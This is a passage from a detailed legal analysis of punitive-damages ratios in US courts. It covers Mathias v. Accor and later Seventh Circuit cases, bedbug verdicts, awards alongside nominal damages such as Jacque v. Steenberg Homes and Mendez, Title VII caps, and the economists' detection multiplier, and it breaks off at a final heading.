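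Sharkey was probably right about this case. The motel's concealment put the siblings in Room 504, whereas most of the evidence about State Farm's national practices concerned other kinds of claim. The award also does not depend on deterrence alone. Posner did not go through the five signs of reprehensibility, but his account of the facts shows all of them except a financially vulnerable victim. The harm was physical, the company disregarded its guests' health, it did so repeatedly, and it lied.

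The Harvard Law Review published Shavell's (2007) essay on the opinion and the proper size of punitive damages. Ellen Bublick's *Mathias V Accor Economy Lodging* (2023), written for a book on landmark punitive damages cases, examines Posner's message and method.

### Later cases in the Seventh Circuit

The Wisconsin Law Journal (2005) complained that the court had disavowed its reasoning in *Mathias* when it ruled on whether another plaintiff could meet the $75,000 minimum for bringing a claim in federal court. The plaintiff's compensation would have been about $7,200, so punitive damages had to supply the rest. The judges reasoned that the jury would have to award more than ten times the compensation, but the journal calculated that 9.4 times would be enough.

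The Seventh Circuit reconsidered *Mathias* most fully in *Saccameno v. U.S. Bank* (2019). Monette Saccameno had made the mortgage payments that her bankruptcy plan required. In 2013 an employee of Ocwen, the company that serviced her loan, recorded the bankruptcy as dismissed when the court had discharged her debts. Ocwen fixed that mistake within about a month, but then wrongly claimed that Saccameno had missed two payments and began rejecting her new payments. It apparently did not discover the miscount until the second day of the trial.

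The jury awarded the plaintiff $82,000 in compensation under an Illinois consumer fraud statute, $500,000 on other claims, and $3 million in punitive damages under the fraud statute. The punitive award was almost 37 times the $82,000, practically the same ratio as in *Mathias*. The trial judge instead compared it with the whole $582,000, a ratio of about 5 to 1, and upheld the award.

The Seventh Circuit thought the choice between the two ratios should not matter much, because Ocwen's conduct was the same either way. It took from *Mathias* three situations in which a high ratio may be proper: a low probability of detection, harm mainly to dignity, and a risk that the defendant could otherwise act with impunity. It found that Saccameno's award did not qualify. Ocwen had been indifferent but not malicious, whereas the motel's acts were "incredibly reprehensible". The $3 million award was not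 a "modest punishment" like the $186,000 in *Mathias*. And $82,000 was substantial enough that a court did not need a huge multiplier to reflect the harm. The court cut the punitive damages to $582,000, equal to her total compensation and about seven times the $82,000.

The modest size of the punitive award matters, even though the Supreme Court's exception does not mention the award's dollar amount. Under *Saccameno*, a court weighing a high ratio also considers the absolute sum, so 37 times a small loss is easier to defend than 37 times a medium one.

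Ocwen had also objected that a comparison with losing its licence would justify almost any award, a weakness Posner's opinion shares. The judges partly agreed, since Illinois was unlikely to revoke a company's licence for overstating one customer's debt by a few thousand dollars. They kept the licence in the comparison as a sign of how seriously the state regarded the conduct, but warned that it would exaggerate that seriousness if used alone, while the $50,000 civil fine would understate it.

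Lawyers at Mayer Brown, who had filed a brief for the US Chamber of Commerce urging a reduction, praised the decision as one of the most thorough attempts to apply *Gore* and *Campbell*. Michael Elias Shammas was less impressed in *Are Circuit Courts Right to Deny Jurors the Ability to Set Punitive*, stressing that the appeals court had overruled both the jury and the trial judge.

Eight months after *Saccameno*, the same court cited *Mathias* in *Sommerfield v. Knasiak* (Wood, 2020), which upheld $540,000 in punitive damages against a Chicago police sergeant who had subjected an officer to years of anti-Semitic abuse and brought about his suspension. The ratio was 5.8 to 1 or 9.94 to 1, depending on whether the court counted an earlier verdict against the city. Wood noted that the court had upheld much higher ratios, including the one in *Mathias* and a 50-to-1 award in a sex discrimination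 case, though an award below 10 to 1 hardly needed that support.

Charles Curry sold a bodybuilding supplement called Diesel Test, and Revolution Laboratories began selling another under the same name. When Curry told the company to stop, its president proposed to "let him sue us" while it used up its labels. The jury set Curry's actual damages at $2,500 and ordered the company and its two executives to pay $300,000 each in punitive damages, 120 times his loss. Hamilton (2024), in *Curry v. Revolution Laboratories, LLC*, upheld the awards without relying on *Mathias*. He added to Curry's loss the $547,095 in wrongful profits that the defendants had to hand over, which brought each ratio below 1 to 1.

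Hamilton called *Mathias* a good example of a higher ratio when compensatory damages are small, but he also called the case egregious and noted that the bites were physical injuries. Revolution's conduct was not extreme, and he described a ratio of 120 to 1 as well beyond what the Constitution typically allows. The court was evidently more comfortable enlarging its measure of the harm than allowing a very large multiple of a small one.

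When losses are large, the Seventh Circuit has acted roughly as Posner's remark about oil spills would suggest. Hamilton recalled that in *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* (2020), a trade-secrets case with $140 million in compensation, the court had reduced a punitive award of only twice that amount. Very bad conduct does not remove the limit in other circuits either. In 2026 the Third Circuit found a company's conduct "exceedingly reprehensible" but allowed punitive damages of no more than $2 million, four times the compensation.

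### A larger bedbug verdict in Ventura

Bedbug cases do not always end in punitive damages. In the California case *McKindra v. Tharaldson Financial Group, Inc* (Miller, 2020), the verdict gave one hotel guest $375,000 in compensation and $50,000 in punitive damages. The hotel had admitted negligence, according to *Court of Appeal reverses compensatory and punitive damages*, an account by its own law firm, GMSR. The appeals court reversed the punitive award because it found too little evidence that the hotel had intentionally inflicted distress.

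Five years later another California jury awarded much more. Alvaro Gutierrez and Ramiro Sanchez spent one night in February 2020 at the Shores Inn, near the beach in Ventura. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bed bugs in Ventura hotel lead to $2-million jury ruling* (2025), the jury awarded Gutierrez $400,000 and Sanchez $600,000 for pain, disfigurement and distress. It added $500,000 each in punitive damages, for an overall ratio of 1 to 1.

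Horvitz & Levy's *Ventura County jury awards $1 million in punitive damages* (2025), a note by a firm of appellate lawyers, compared the verdict with *Mathias* and remarked that it "raises the bar". That is true in dollars, since each punitive award was about 2.7 times the $186,000 each sibling received in Chicago, before allowing for inflation. But the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was far lower than in *Mathias*, almost entirely because the compensation was larger. If the Chicago jury had valued each sibling's bites at $500,000, the same $186,000 would have been a ratio of about 0.4 to 1, and Posner would have had little to explain. The Ventura jury's $500,000 punitive award would have been 100 times the loss, and open to serious constitutional challenge, if it had valued the bites at $5,000.

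The hotel's conduct was also in dispute. In Green Lodging News' *Jury Awards $2 Million in Landmark Bed Bug Case Against California Hotel*, the plaintiffs' side said experts had testified that the infestation was long-standing and that complaints had been ignored. The owner, Dario Pini, told the Santa Barbara Independent that nobody had complained before the two men stayed there. The newspaper found four online reviews mentioning bedbugs, but only one, from 2007, predated their visit. Neither account includes anything like the refused $500 spraying or the instruction to say "ticks" in Mathias, so the larger punishment may have gone to the less blameworthy hotel.

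After the verdict, someone found an anonymous note alleging that a juror had called the hotel an eyesore that should come down. The judge signed the judgment in July 2025, adding $94,247 in interest, and later refused a new trial. Pini said the hotel took in less than $2 million a year and might close if it had to pay. Posner's reasons for a high ratio would hardly apply to the Ventura plaintiffs, whose compensation alone was large enough to attract a lawyer and hurt the hotel.

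## Nominal damages for trespass and violated rights

The juries in the bedbug cases awarded compensatory damages for the bites, but some plaintiffs receive only $1 in nominal damages, and a nine-to-one limit would leave them with $9 in punitive damages. The appeals courts in the cases below all refused to enforce that limit, but they still needed a way to decide when an award was excessive. Final awards in the main cases ranged from $5,000 to $300,000 per plaintiff, and the courts' methods explain that range almost as much as the defendants' conduct does.

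### A dollar as the denominator

A small compensatory award measures the harm, at least roughly, so a multiple of the award bears some relation to it. Lionel Simon's $5,000 was what he had paid his lawyer, and the award would have doubled if the lawyer had charged twice as much. Nominal damages do not vary with the harm, so a landowner gets $1 whether a stranger crosses the lawn in a minute or spends the afternoon there.

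The usual $1 award of nominal damages is only a custom. In 1995 a Texas sheriff's officers illegally strip-searched customers at a nightclub. Three of the customers went to trial but could not prove a specific injury. The judge gave each of them $100 in nominal damages instead of $1, "given the value of today's dollar". The sheriff argued on appeal that the figure should have been $1. In *Williams v. Kaufman County* (2003), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed with the judge that $100 had become "an insignificant sum". Each plaintiff also won $15,000 in punitive damages, so the judge's adjustment for inflation made the ratio 150 to 1 instead of 15,000 to 1.

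Plaintiffs also receive nominal damages for different reasons. Some have lost nothing, while others have suffered but cannot show how much of their suffering the defendant caused, like a mother whom police detained on the night her son died. A company may get $1 for a trespass because its real loss falls under another claim in the same lawsuit. A judge cannot tell these cases apart from the award alone, and so has to look at the facts before deciding whether the higher-ratio exception applies.

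### Whether a nominal award is enough

States differ on whether punitive damages can be added to nominal ones, and the question of ratio arises only where they can. Wisconsin's general rule against it comes from *Barnard v. Cohen*, a 1917 libel case in which the state's supreme court did little more than assert that authority and reason supported the rule. Wisconsin courts have since explained that a person who cannot show harm has only a nominal interest at stake, and that society therefore has little reason to deter the conduct.

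W. Page Keeton and his co-authors, in the 1984 edition of a leading textbook on torts, reported that only a minority of courts accepted nominal damages as enough to support punitive damages. They preferred the minority view because nominal damages are typical of the "petty outrages" that victims have least incentive to take to court. Missouri is among the states that follow that view. The U.S. Supreme Court's exception allowing higher ratios does not settle the disagreement, because it concerns how much a state may award, and states remain free to award no punitive damages.

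Federal courts disagree as well, partly because they apply different statutes. Higginbotham (2008), in *Abner, et al v. KS City So Railroad*, explained that in the Fifth Circuit, someone whose constitutional rights were violated can win punitive damages without proving a loss, but a victim of housing discrimination has to prove actual damages first. A victim of employment discrimination can win punitive damages without an award of compensatory or nominal damages. The First Circuit, by contrast, had thrown out a punitive award in an employment case because the plaintiff had no compensatory damages and had not asked for nominal damages in time.

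### A mobile home across a field: Jacque v. Steenberg Homes

Harvey and Lois Jacque, a retired farming couple, owned about 170 acres near Wilke's Lake in Wisconsin. In the fall of 1993, a neighbour bought a mobile home from Steenberg Homes, with delivery included in the price. The private road to the neighbour's lot was covered in up to seven feet of snow and had a sharp curve where the movers would have needed to put the home on rollers, so crossing the Jacques' field was easier. Steenberg asked for permission several times, and the couple always refused. In the 1980s they had lost land worth more than $10,000 to other neighbours through adverse possession, a rule that lets someone who uses another person's land for long enough become its owner.

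On the morning of February 15, 1994, Harvey Jacque saw the home parked beside his property and learned that the movers planned to cross his land. The Jacques called in neighbours and the town chairman, and showed Steenberg's assistant manager an aerial map and a book of property boundaries. The assistant manager asked how much money it would take. Jacque replied that it was not a question of money and that the company should follow the road.

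Two employees testified that when the assistant manager came out of the house, he told them to "just get the home in there any way you can". One of them added that he had orders to park the company truck where it would stop anyone from coming down the road and seeing the route. The movers cut a path through the snow with a small loader and hauled the home across the field. Both employees said the assistant manager giggled and laughed when they reported back. He disputed their account. The sheriff's department gave him a $30 citation.

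The Jacques sued for intentional trespass. Steenberg admitted the trespass only after they had presented their evidence, then argued from *Barnard* that they could not recover punitive damages without compensatory damages. The jury awarded $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge set aside the punitive award, and an intermediate court reluctantly agreed that precedent required this. In May 1997 the Wisconsin Supreme Court restored the full $100,000 without dissent.

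Bablitch (1997), in *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc.*, reasoned that every intentional trespass does actual harm, whether or not anyone can measure it, because the owner loses control over who may enter. The right to exclude others is one of the most important parts of owning land. He drew on the legal scholar Felix Cohen, who had described property as a label telling the world to keep off without the owner's permission, signed by both a private citizen and the state. The Jacques' refusal had no practical meaning without the state's backing.

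To show that $1 in damages gave a landowner's right no real backing, Bablitch cited *Merest v. Harvey*, an English case of 1814. A magistrate had insisted on joining a landowner's bird shoot, threatened to have him jailed, and dared him to sue. The court upheld damages of £500 although the magistrate had done little actual harm. It imagined a man who walks up and down outside a gentleman's window, looks in while the gentleman is at dinner, and then offers a halfpenny as "the full extent of the mischief". Bablitch likened Steenberg's $30 citation to that halfpenny.

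His argument was stronger because Steenberg delivered mobile homes for a living and was likely to face the same choice again between a difficult road and someone's field. If a trespass cost $31, the field would be cheaper every time. Bablitch wrote that an award has to exceed the profit from the misconduct in order to deter it. He added that landowners who trust the courts are less likely to take the law into their own hands, and that the prospect of a large award gives them a reason to sue. Six years later, in *Mathias*, Posner made similar points about revenge, profit and the incentive to sue.

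The Wisconsin court ruled a year after *Gore* and six years before *Campbell*, so it had to apply the three guideposts but faced no single-digit presumption. On reprehensibility, it stressed the couple's repeated refusals and the company's deceit in leaving their kitchen as if the matter were settled. On the second guidepost, Bablitch conceded that a "breathtaking" ratio of 100,000 to 1 could not stand if $1 reflected the actual harm. He concluded that a multiplier helps little when damages are nominal, and he pointed to injuries that are hard to detect and noneconomic harm that is hard to measure, two of the situations Stevens had mentioned in *Gore*.

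Bablitch's treatment of the third guidepost is less convincing. The maximum penalty for trespass was $1,000, which he considered largely irrelevant because the legislature could hardly have had conduct like Steenberg's in mind. But the statute applied to anyone who entered land after the owner had told them not to, as Steenberg did. It still covered the offence, although the path through the snow and the mobile home made it more serious. Bablitch also did not estimate what the company had saved by avoiding the road. Clearing the snow and using rollers on one curve would presumably have cost much less than $100,000, so removing the profit justifies only part of the award. The rest depends on how badly the assistant manager behaved and on the need to deter other trespassers.

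The decision also means that a plaintiff with a small compensable loss can receive less than one with only nominal damages. Suppose the movers had broken a $500 fence. A court applying *Campbell* today might measure the ratio against that loss and cut the punitive damages to around $5,000. The Jacques would then receive much less money because they had suffered more harm. Bablitch accepted this, writing that $1 may support $100,000 in punitive damages "where a much larger compensatory award might not". A court could avoid the problem by treating the fence and the trespass as separate wrongs, each with its own punitive award. The Eighth Circuit later did something like this in a case where the wrong accompanying the trespass cost the plaintiff more than $1 million.

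### Machines on a fenced lot: JCB v. Union Planters Bank

JCB makes backhoes, excavators and other heavy equipment, which a St. Louis dealer called Machinery, Inc. bought on credit. Both JCB and a bank, Union Planters, had security interests in the dealer's stock, so each could claim it if the dealer did not pay its debts. When the dealer ran into trouble in 2003, it and JCB agreed to move the remaining JCB machines to a fenced lot next door, which JCB rented. On May 9, a liquidation firm working for the bank entered the lot without notice or permission and took 23 machines.

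JCB demanded the machines back, but the bank auctioned them in July for about $839,000, though there was evidence that they were worth about $1.1 million. The bank had believed its own claim came first, but its officer admitted that he could have sought a court order before taking the machines and had chosen not to.

After a bankruptcy court ruled that JCB had the better claim, a jury considered conversion (treating someone else's goods as one's own) and the trespass on the lot. For the conversion, it awarded $1,446,500 in compensation, including interest, and $1,150,000 in punitive damages. For the trespass, both sides agreed on $1 in compensation because the land had not lost any value, and the jury added $1,087,500 in punitive damages.

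The trial judge saw a single course of wrongful conduct and combined the awards. Punitive damages of about $2.24 million on compensation of about $1.45 million made a ratio of roughly 1.5 to 1, which raised no constitutional problem. Murphy (2008), in *JCB, Inc. v. Union Planters Bank, NA*, separated the awards again. She reasoned that trespass protects land and conversion protects goods, and that the jury had set each amount independently. She upheld the punitive award for conversion, which was about equal to the compensation.

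She found the trespass award "more troublesome", but not only because of its ratio to $1. She quoted the first ground *Campbell* gives for allowing a higher ratio, and the Restatement comment that Souter had cited in *Exxon* two months earlier. She accepted that punitive damages can be constitutional alongside a nominal award, even though the ratio will always be large. In 2003, her court had upheld $1.25 million in punitive damages on a claim for breach of fiduciary duty for which the plaintiff received only nominal damages.

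Murphy therefore looked for comparable penalties. Missouri's criminal fine for trespass was $2,000, or double a corporation's gain from the offence. The largest award she found in a similar Missouri case was $400,000, for trespass and conversion, against a repair company that had seized a couple's bulldozer over an unpaid bill. Neither JCB nor the bank had suggested an alternative figure. But the bank had cited *Jacque*, and Murphy took this to mean it would have had notice of a penalty of up to $100,000. She cut the trespass award by 90%, to $108,750.

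The method's strength is that it ties the sum to fair notice, as *Gore* requires. But the notice was rather artificial, since it came from a Wisconsin decision about a snow-covered field, which the bank's lawyers cited years after the trespass. One tenth was a convenient fraction that happened to produce a figure close to $100,000. Murphy also did not calculate double the bank's gain. If the auction proceeds counted as gain from the trespass, the fine could have been nearly $1.7 million, more than the jury awarded. She might have answered that the bank made its money by selling the machines and gained nothing from the land.

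Judge Colloton dissented on this issue and would have upheld the whole verdict. Because the bank had entered the lot solely to take the machines, he combined the awards for trespass and conversion and found a ratio below 2 to 1. Missouri sometimes lets a jury set one punitive award for both, and the bank had not argued that the sum was excessive under Missouri law. He saw no reason for a federal court to separate the awards on constitutional grounds when state law allowed them to be combined. He also thought the majority was inconsistent, because it relied partly on the purpose of the trespass to justify more than $100,000 in punitive damages on $1 in nominal damages, but refused to give the conversion full weight.

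Colloton was right that the $1 alone is a poor measure of this trespass, given the $1.45 million loss that followed. His approach also avoids the broken-fence problem, since it does not matter which claim the loss is assigned to. But it does not necessarily save the award, because $1.45 million is substantial compensation. A court that followed the 1-to-1 remark in *Campbell* would have cut the combined punitive damages to about that sum. The majority left JCB with $1,258,750, which is not much less. The two approaches give very different results only if a court allows something like the 4-to-1 ratio that Colloton cited as precedent.

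### Searches and arrests

The problem of the $1 denominator arises more often in lawsuits against the police. Section 1983, a federal statute, allows people to sue officials who violate their constitutional rights, but an illegal search may leave no bills or lasting injuries. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Smith v. Wade* (1983) that punitive damages may be "the only significant remedy available" in such cases.

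In the Texas nightclub search, for example, the warrant covered the premises and five named people, but Sheriff Harris had his officers strip-search scores of other customers without any specific reason to suspect them. Witnesses described racial slurs and doubtful privacy. Seventeen people sued, and most of them settled for a total of $65,400, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. Kaufman County*. Three went to trial without a jury. The judge wrote that such conduct "simply cannot be tolerated in a civilized society" and awarded them $15,100 each, including $100 in nominal damages.

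The Fifth Circuit upheld the awards. It reasoned that violations of constitutional rights often lead only to nominal damages, so strict proportionality would effectively abolish punitive damages for them. In a footnote, it distinguished *Campbell*, decided only months earlier, because a judge rather than a jury had set the award, the sum was much smaller, and the other damages were nominal. The first distinction is weak because due process limits judges as well as juries. The size of the award is a better distinction, and the Seventh Circuit later relied on a similar point in *Saccameno*.

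The Fifth Circuit then compared the $15,000 with other awards. The Second Circuit had written that $10,000 on top of nominal damages was approaching the constitutional limit. The Seventh Circuit had cut an award for the illegal strip search of a prisoner from $15,000 to $6,000. New Mexico's highest court had approved $62,500 and $37,500 for two strip-searched high school students, though each also received $50,000 in compensation. The Fifth Circuit admitted that $15,000 might be slightly higher than other circuits had allowed, but deferred to the trial judge.

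At least one trial judge gave the ratio even less weight. According to *Judge Jones allows punitive damages at 15,000 to 1* (2006), a post on a Virginia law blog, the jurors in *Givens v. O'Quinn* first awarded $0 in compensation and then $1, with punitive damages of $5,000 and $15,000. Chief Judge Jones upheld the punitive awards, reasoning that the ratio is not decisive when a plaintiff has only nominal damages.

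*Mendez v. County of San Bernardino* ended with a much lower sum. On July 2, 2002, a police officer in California shot and killed Evangelina Mendez's deaf-mute son Ignacio during an armed standoff in a neighbour's driveway. Mendez was a witness and nobody suspected her of a crime. Officers kept her in police cars for about two hours, took her to a station, and questioned her before she knew that her son was dead.

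Mendez did not speak or read English. Deputy Cesar Reyes, who was translating, told her to sign an English form that gave the police permission to search her home, but did not translate it. When she asked whether the search was necessary, he said, "This is a paper you need to sign." The police let her go at five or six in the morning, and she came home to a ransacked house.

The jury found that Reyes had falsely arrested Mendez and illegally searched her home. It awarded her $1 for each violation and $250,000 in punitive damages for his recklessness. Her distress was obvious, but she had offered little evidence to separate the effects of the arrest and search from her grief. The nominal award reflected how little evidence she had offered and did not show that the police had done her no harm.

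The trial judge found $250,000 excessive. The county proposed $18, nine times her $2, but the judge thought that would not deter other officers and chose $5,000. Fisher (2008), in *Mendez v. County of San Bernardino*, upheld that decision for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. He thought that violations of constitutional rights are far more likely than other wrongs to fall within the higher-ratio exception, and that ratios above nine generally do not violate due process when the victim has no compensable injury. But he still considered the ratio, and 125,000 to 1 counted against Mendez, as did the trial judge's findings that Reyes had acted without malice and only once.

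The $5,000 award was still 2,500 times her nominal damages, so the ratio cannot explain why it was acceptable and $250,000 was not. Fisher did not explain why $5,000 was the right sum, and perhaps did not need to, because he was only reviewing a figure the trial judge had chosen. The Ninth Circuit (2013) followed *Mendez* in a similar suit by the Padgetts, who had won nominal damages. It ruled that $200,000 in punitive damages was excessive but a reduced award of $10,000 was not.

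Such small sums look less inadequate once lawyers' fees are included. In civil rights cases, Congress addressed Posner's worry about attracting a lawyer by allowing courts to make the losing side pay the winner's reasonable fees. Mendez's lawyers asked for $727,307. The trial judge was so shocked that he awarded nothing, but Fisher ordered him to set a reasonable fee. Even the county had accepted that $390,225 worth of work was reasonable, though it wanted a 75 percent discount because Mendez had won so little.

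Her punitive award mattered to this dispute as well, because a court may refuse attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins only nominal damages, and punitive damages take a victory out of that category. A $5,000 award can therefore help a plaintiff recover a much larger sum in fees. But landowners like the Jacques usually have to pay their lawyers out of what they win, so a $5,000 award would give them little reason to sue.

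### Awards under a statutory cap

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination. In 1991 Congress allowed victims to win punitive damages from employers who discriminate with malice or reckless indifference. It also capped punitive damages and most compensation for noneconomic harm at a combined $50,000 to $300,000 per plaintiff, depending on the employer's size.

In *Abner*, eight African American employees of the Kansas City Southern railroad sued over conditions at its diesel shop in Shreveport, Louisiana. They described racist graffiti that stayed up for months or years, wires bent into nooses, and foremen who insulted and threatened them. After one jury failed to agree, a second awarded each man $125,000 in punitive damages, $1 million in all, but no compensatory damages. The judge then added $1 in nominal damages for each.

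Higginbotham upheld the awards with little reference to the guideposts. He reasoned that Congress had already set "the tolerable proportion" by imposing a cap and requiring a high degree of blame, so *Gore* would matter only if the cap itself was unconstitutional. He dismissed the $1 as a "ceremonial anchor" that plaintiffs in such cases do not need. He quoted a Second Circuit opinion that called it unseemly for an employer to escape punishment because a victim happened to be resilient enough to avoid harm. This answers the reasoning behind Wisconsin's *Barnard* rule, since a lack of provable loss may be due more to the victim's resilience than to the nature of the conduct.

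Six years later the Ninth Circuit reached a similar result by a less direct route. Angela Aguilar worked for about a year at ASARCO's copper mine near Tucson, Arizona. A jury found that she had suffered sexual harassment and awarded her $1 in nominal damages and $868,750 in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to the $300,000 cap. In 2013 a panel of three appeals judges cut it again, to $125,000, after searching discrimination cases for the highest ratio a court had allowed and finding 125,000 to 1 in *Abner*.

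The panel had treated the nominal dollar as a measure of the harm. If the judge in *Abner* had given each man $100 in nominal damages, as the judge in the nightclub case did, the ratio would have been 1,250 to 1, and the panel's method would have supported only $1,250 for Aguilar. Comparing the punitive awards in dollars would have made more sense, with the $125,000 as an example of what one court had allowed for serious harassment.

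Judge Hurwitz dissented in part. According to Justia's *State of Arizona v. ASARCO* (2013), he agreed with the other two judges that the Constitution did not require a single-digit ratio, but he would have upheld the $300,000 because it was within the cap. In December 2014 a larger panel of 11 judges unanimously restored that sum. The Ninth Circuit's *Arizona v. ASARCO LLC* (2014) left open the possibility that an award under a carefully drafted statute could still violate due process. According to Horvitz & Levy's *En banc Ninth Circuit* (2014), the main reason for the decision was that Title VII specifies both the state of mind that exposes employers to punitive damages and how much they might have to pay. The firm objected that lower courts would not know which other statutes were "robust" enough to receive the same treatment. Midpage's *State of Arizona v. Asarco LLC* (2014), an online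 case summary, lists *Mendez* as partly overruled by the decision, so Fisher's opinion is a less secure guide than it was.

Tager (2014), in *Why The Ninth Circuit Should Hold That The Punitive Damages Award*, had argued for a different use of the cap. Courts would compare a company's conduct with the conduct in other Title VII cases, then choose a sum between zero and $299,999 according to how bad it was. This addresses a weakness of relying on the cap alone, which gives employers notice of the most they may have to pay but does not distinguish bad conduct from worse. The law forbids judges to tell jurors about the cap, so the jury that awarded Aguilar $868,750 did not know that the limit was $300,000. An award of $5 million for far worse harassment would have been reduced to the same final sum. Tager's method would separate such cases, but it would also give judges much of the discretion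 that Congress gave to juries.

### Choosing a sum without a ratio

The methods would produce different punitive awards for the trespass on the Jacques' field. A court that enforced a nine-to-one ratio would allow $9. A court that relied on the trespass statute would allow $1,000, the maximum penalty. The Fifth Circuit similarly cut punitive damages in a housing discrimination case from $100,000 to $55,000, the highest civil penalty for a first offence. A court that preferred a modest sum, like the judge in *Mendez*, might choose $5,000 or $10,000. The Wisconsin court disregarded both the ratio and the statute and allowed $100,000.

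Courts are right to disregard the ratio here, because nominal damages of $1 do not measure harm. But the court then has only reprehensibility to go on, which can show that one act was worse than another but not how much to award for either. Nothing in Bablitch's reasoning in *Jacque*, for example, explains why the award should be $100,000 rather than $40,000.

Comparing an award with earlier ones supplies the missing benchmark and treats similar defendants alike. But the comparison is only as reliable as the earlier awards, and there may be very few. The Wisconsin jury did not have to explain its $100,000 award, yet that figure became the benchmark for a bank's entry into a fenced lot in Missouri. The police cases offer a better basis for comparison because there are more of them, although Fisher did not compare Mendez's $5,000 with the $15,000 awards in *Williams*.

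Of these figures, a defendant could have looked up only the statutory limit beforehand. The limit works well under Title VII because Congress wrote that cap for lawsuits over serious misconduct. But a legislature that sets a $1,000 maximum for trespass may be thinking mainly of hunters and trespassers on foot, and a delivery company could treat that sum as an ordinary business cost.

Modest awards have the opposite problem to Wisconsin's $100,000. They may be enough for an individual such as Reyes, for whom $5,000 is a serious penalty, but a company could easily absorb them. Judges also often choose these amounts without giving reasons, which makes them hard to predict or criticise.

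Bablitch's remark about profit suggests a more definite starting point: a court could take what the defendant saved or gained by violating the right, then add enough to make the violation lose money. For Steenberg, the saving would be the cost of taking the road, and for the bank, perhaps the time and expense of getting a court order before seizing the machines. Both amounts could be proved, although neither court asked for them. This approach would not help in Mendez's case, because Reyes gained nothing from leaving the form untranslated, and the same is true of most harassment at work. In such cases, courts have little guidance beyond earlier awards and any limit a legislature has set.

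## Injuries that are hard to detect

Many victims of small wrongs never sue, because they do not realise that they have lost anything or that anyone is to blame. In *Gore*, Stevens allowed for a higher ratio where "the injury is hard to detect", but he did not say how much higher. Economists have a formula for the increase, which in some cases produces awards thousands of times the loss. The U.S. Supreme Court has not adopted it, and two of its decisions leave little room for it.

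### What can stay hidden

A victim can fail to notice an injury. Ira Gore might never have learned that he had overpaid for his car if he had not wanted it to look "snazzier than it normally would appear", as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted.

In other cases the victim sees the loss but cannot tell that someone wrongly caused it. In its 2001 opinion in the Campbells' case, the Utah Supreme Court described how State Farm rewarded adjusters who paid less than the market value of claims. Customers could see how much they were paid but not the company's file on their claim, and State Farm's own witnesses testified that it routinely destroyed documents so that opponents could not obtain them in lawsuits.

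Some victims know what happened and who did it but do not sue. Motel guests bitten by bedbugs may take a refund and go home. State Farm seems to have relied on such reluctance, since the trial judge found that it aimed its practices at people it thought less likely to object, including women, elderly customers and members of poor minorities.

People also sometimes call a harm hidden when no harm has happened. Krauss (2007), in *Punitive Damages and the Supreme Court*, gives the example of a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. The driver has endangered others and may have committed a crime, but he owes no damages because tort law requires both a wrong and a resulting harm.

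Stevens's phrase plainly covers Gore's paint. It arguably covers the underpaid insurance customer, although Souter's later word in *Exxon*, "wrongdoing", fits that case better. The injury to the guest who takes a refund is easy to detect, so only Souter's separate point about the incentive to sue applies to him. The phrase does not cover the drunk driver's safe journey, because there is no injury to detect. A court can count harm that a defendant nearly did to the plaintiff, as the U.S. Supreme Court did with the oil and gas royalties, but that rule does not concern detection.

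### The detection multiplier

A defendant pays nothing if the victim fails to notice the injury, cannot find who caused it or decides not to sue, so the three cases are the same to a defendant weighing the cost of misconduct. On this basis, Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the person responsible had a significant chance of escaping liability.

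In their 2006 brief for the Cato Institute, the same economists imagine someone who can either spend $100 on a safety device or go without it and owe $200 in damages. Rich or poor, he will buy the device. But if victims recover in only 40 percent of such cases, going without the device costs $80 on average, and a company that cares only about money will not buy it.

The detection multiplier corrects this. Let H be the harm and p the probability that a court holds the defendant liable for it. With compensation alone, the defendant expects to pay p × H, which is less than the harm whenever p is below 1. For the expected payment to equal the harm, total liability must be H/p. Compensatory damages make up H of that total, and punitive damages make up the rest, H/p − H = H(1 − p)/p. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is therefore (1 − p)/p. In the example, where p is 0.4, total liability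 rises from $200 to $500, of which $300 is punitive. The defendant again expects to pay $200 and buys the device.

If p is one half, the total is 2H and the ratio is 1 to 1, which is Posner's rule that someone caught half the time should pay twice as much. On a loss of $5,000, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that the defendant has to pay | Total liability | Punitive part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
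| 1 in 2 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 5 | $25,000 | $20,000 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | $50,000 | $45,000 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 in 38.2 | $191,000 | $186,000 | 37.2 to 1 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $250 million | $249,995,000 | 49,999 to 1 |

The right ratio depends only on the defendant's chance of having to pay, not on the size of the loss, whereas the ratio the U.S. Supreme Court permits falls as compensation rises. The single-digit presumption already allows nine to one, which is the right ratio when one victim in ten recovers. A plaintiff who relies on poor odds of detection therefore needs the exception only if fewer than one victim in ten recovers.

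The fourth row is *Mathias*. By this formula, the award was correct if about 2.6 percent of bitten guests recovered damages. That is not implausible, because most people would accept a refund for such a wrong, and refunds of around $100 barely change the calculation for a $5,000 injury. But Posner had no figure for the share of guests who recovered. The motel's proposed limit of $20,000 would have been enough if one bitten guest in five had recovered damages.

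In *Gore*, the formula suggests that hidden injury could justify punitive damages of tens of thousands of dollars, but not $2 million. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed, for the sake of argument, that all 14 Alabama buyers of repainted cars had lost about $4,000 each, or $56,000 together. If only one of them ever recovered, the formula would add $52,000 in punitive damages to his $4,000. The Alabama Supreme Court reached almost the same figure, $50,000, by comparing the case with an earlier one. Another buyer, Yates, had also recovered some compensation, which would halve the total if his car was among the 14.

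The main difficulty is estimating p, the chance that the defendant is held liable. Nobody keeps a record of victims who never come forward, and when p is low, a small error greatly changes the award, which doubles if p is one in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000. A Cato Institute essay on *Campbell* notes that courts also wrongly decide some cases in the defendant's favour, so p has to account for the chance that a victim sues and loses.

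The formula also leaves out blame. Calandrillo accepts this, arguing that courts should award punitive damages only where a defendant might escape liability, and should do so even if the conduct was not egregious. A careless firm whose victims seldom trace their injuries to it would then pay many times the harm, while a man who spat in someone's face in front of a crowd might pay no punitive damages at all. Polinsky and Shavell allow for cases like his, accepting that courts may also need punitive damages to take away illicit gains, which could include the pleasure of spite. The U.S. Supreme Court, by contrast, treats reprehensibility as the most important guidepost, and a careless firm might owe no punitive damages.

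### One in 50,000

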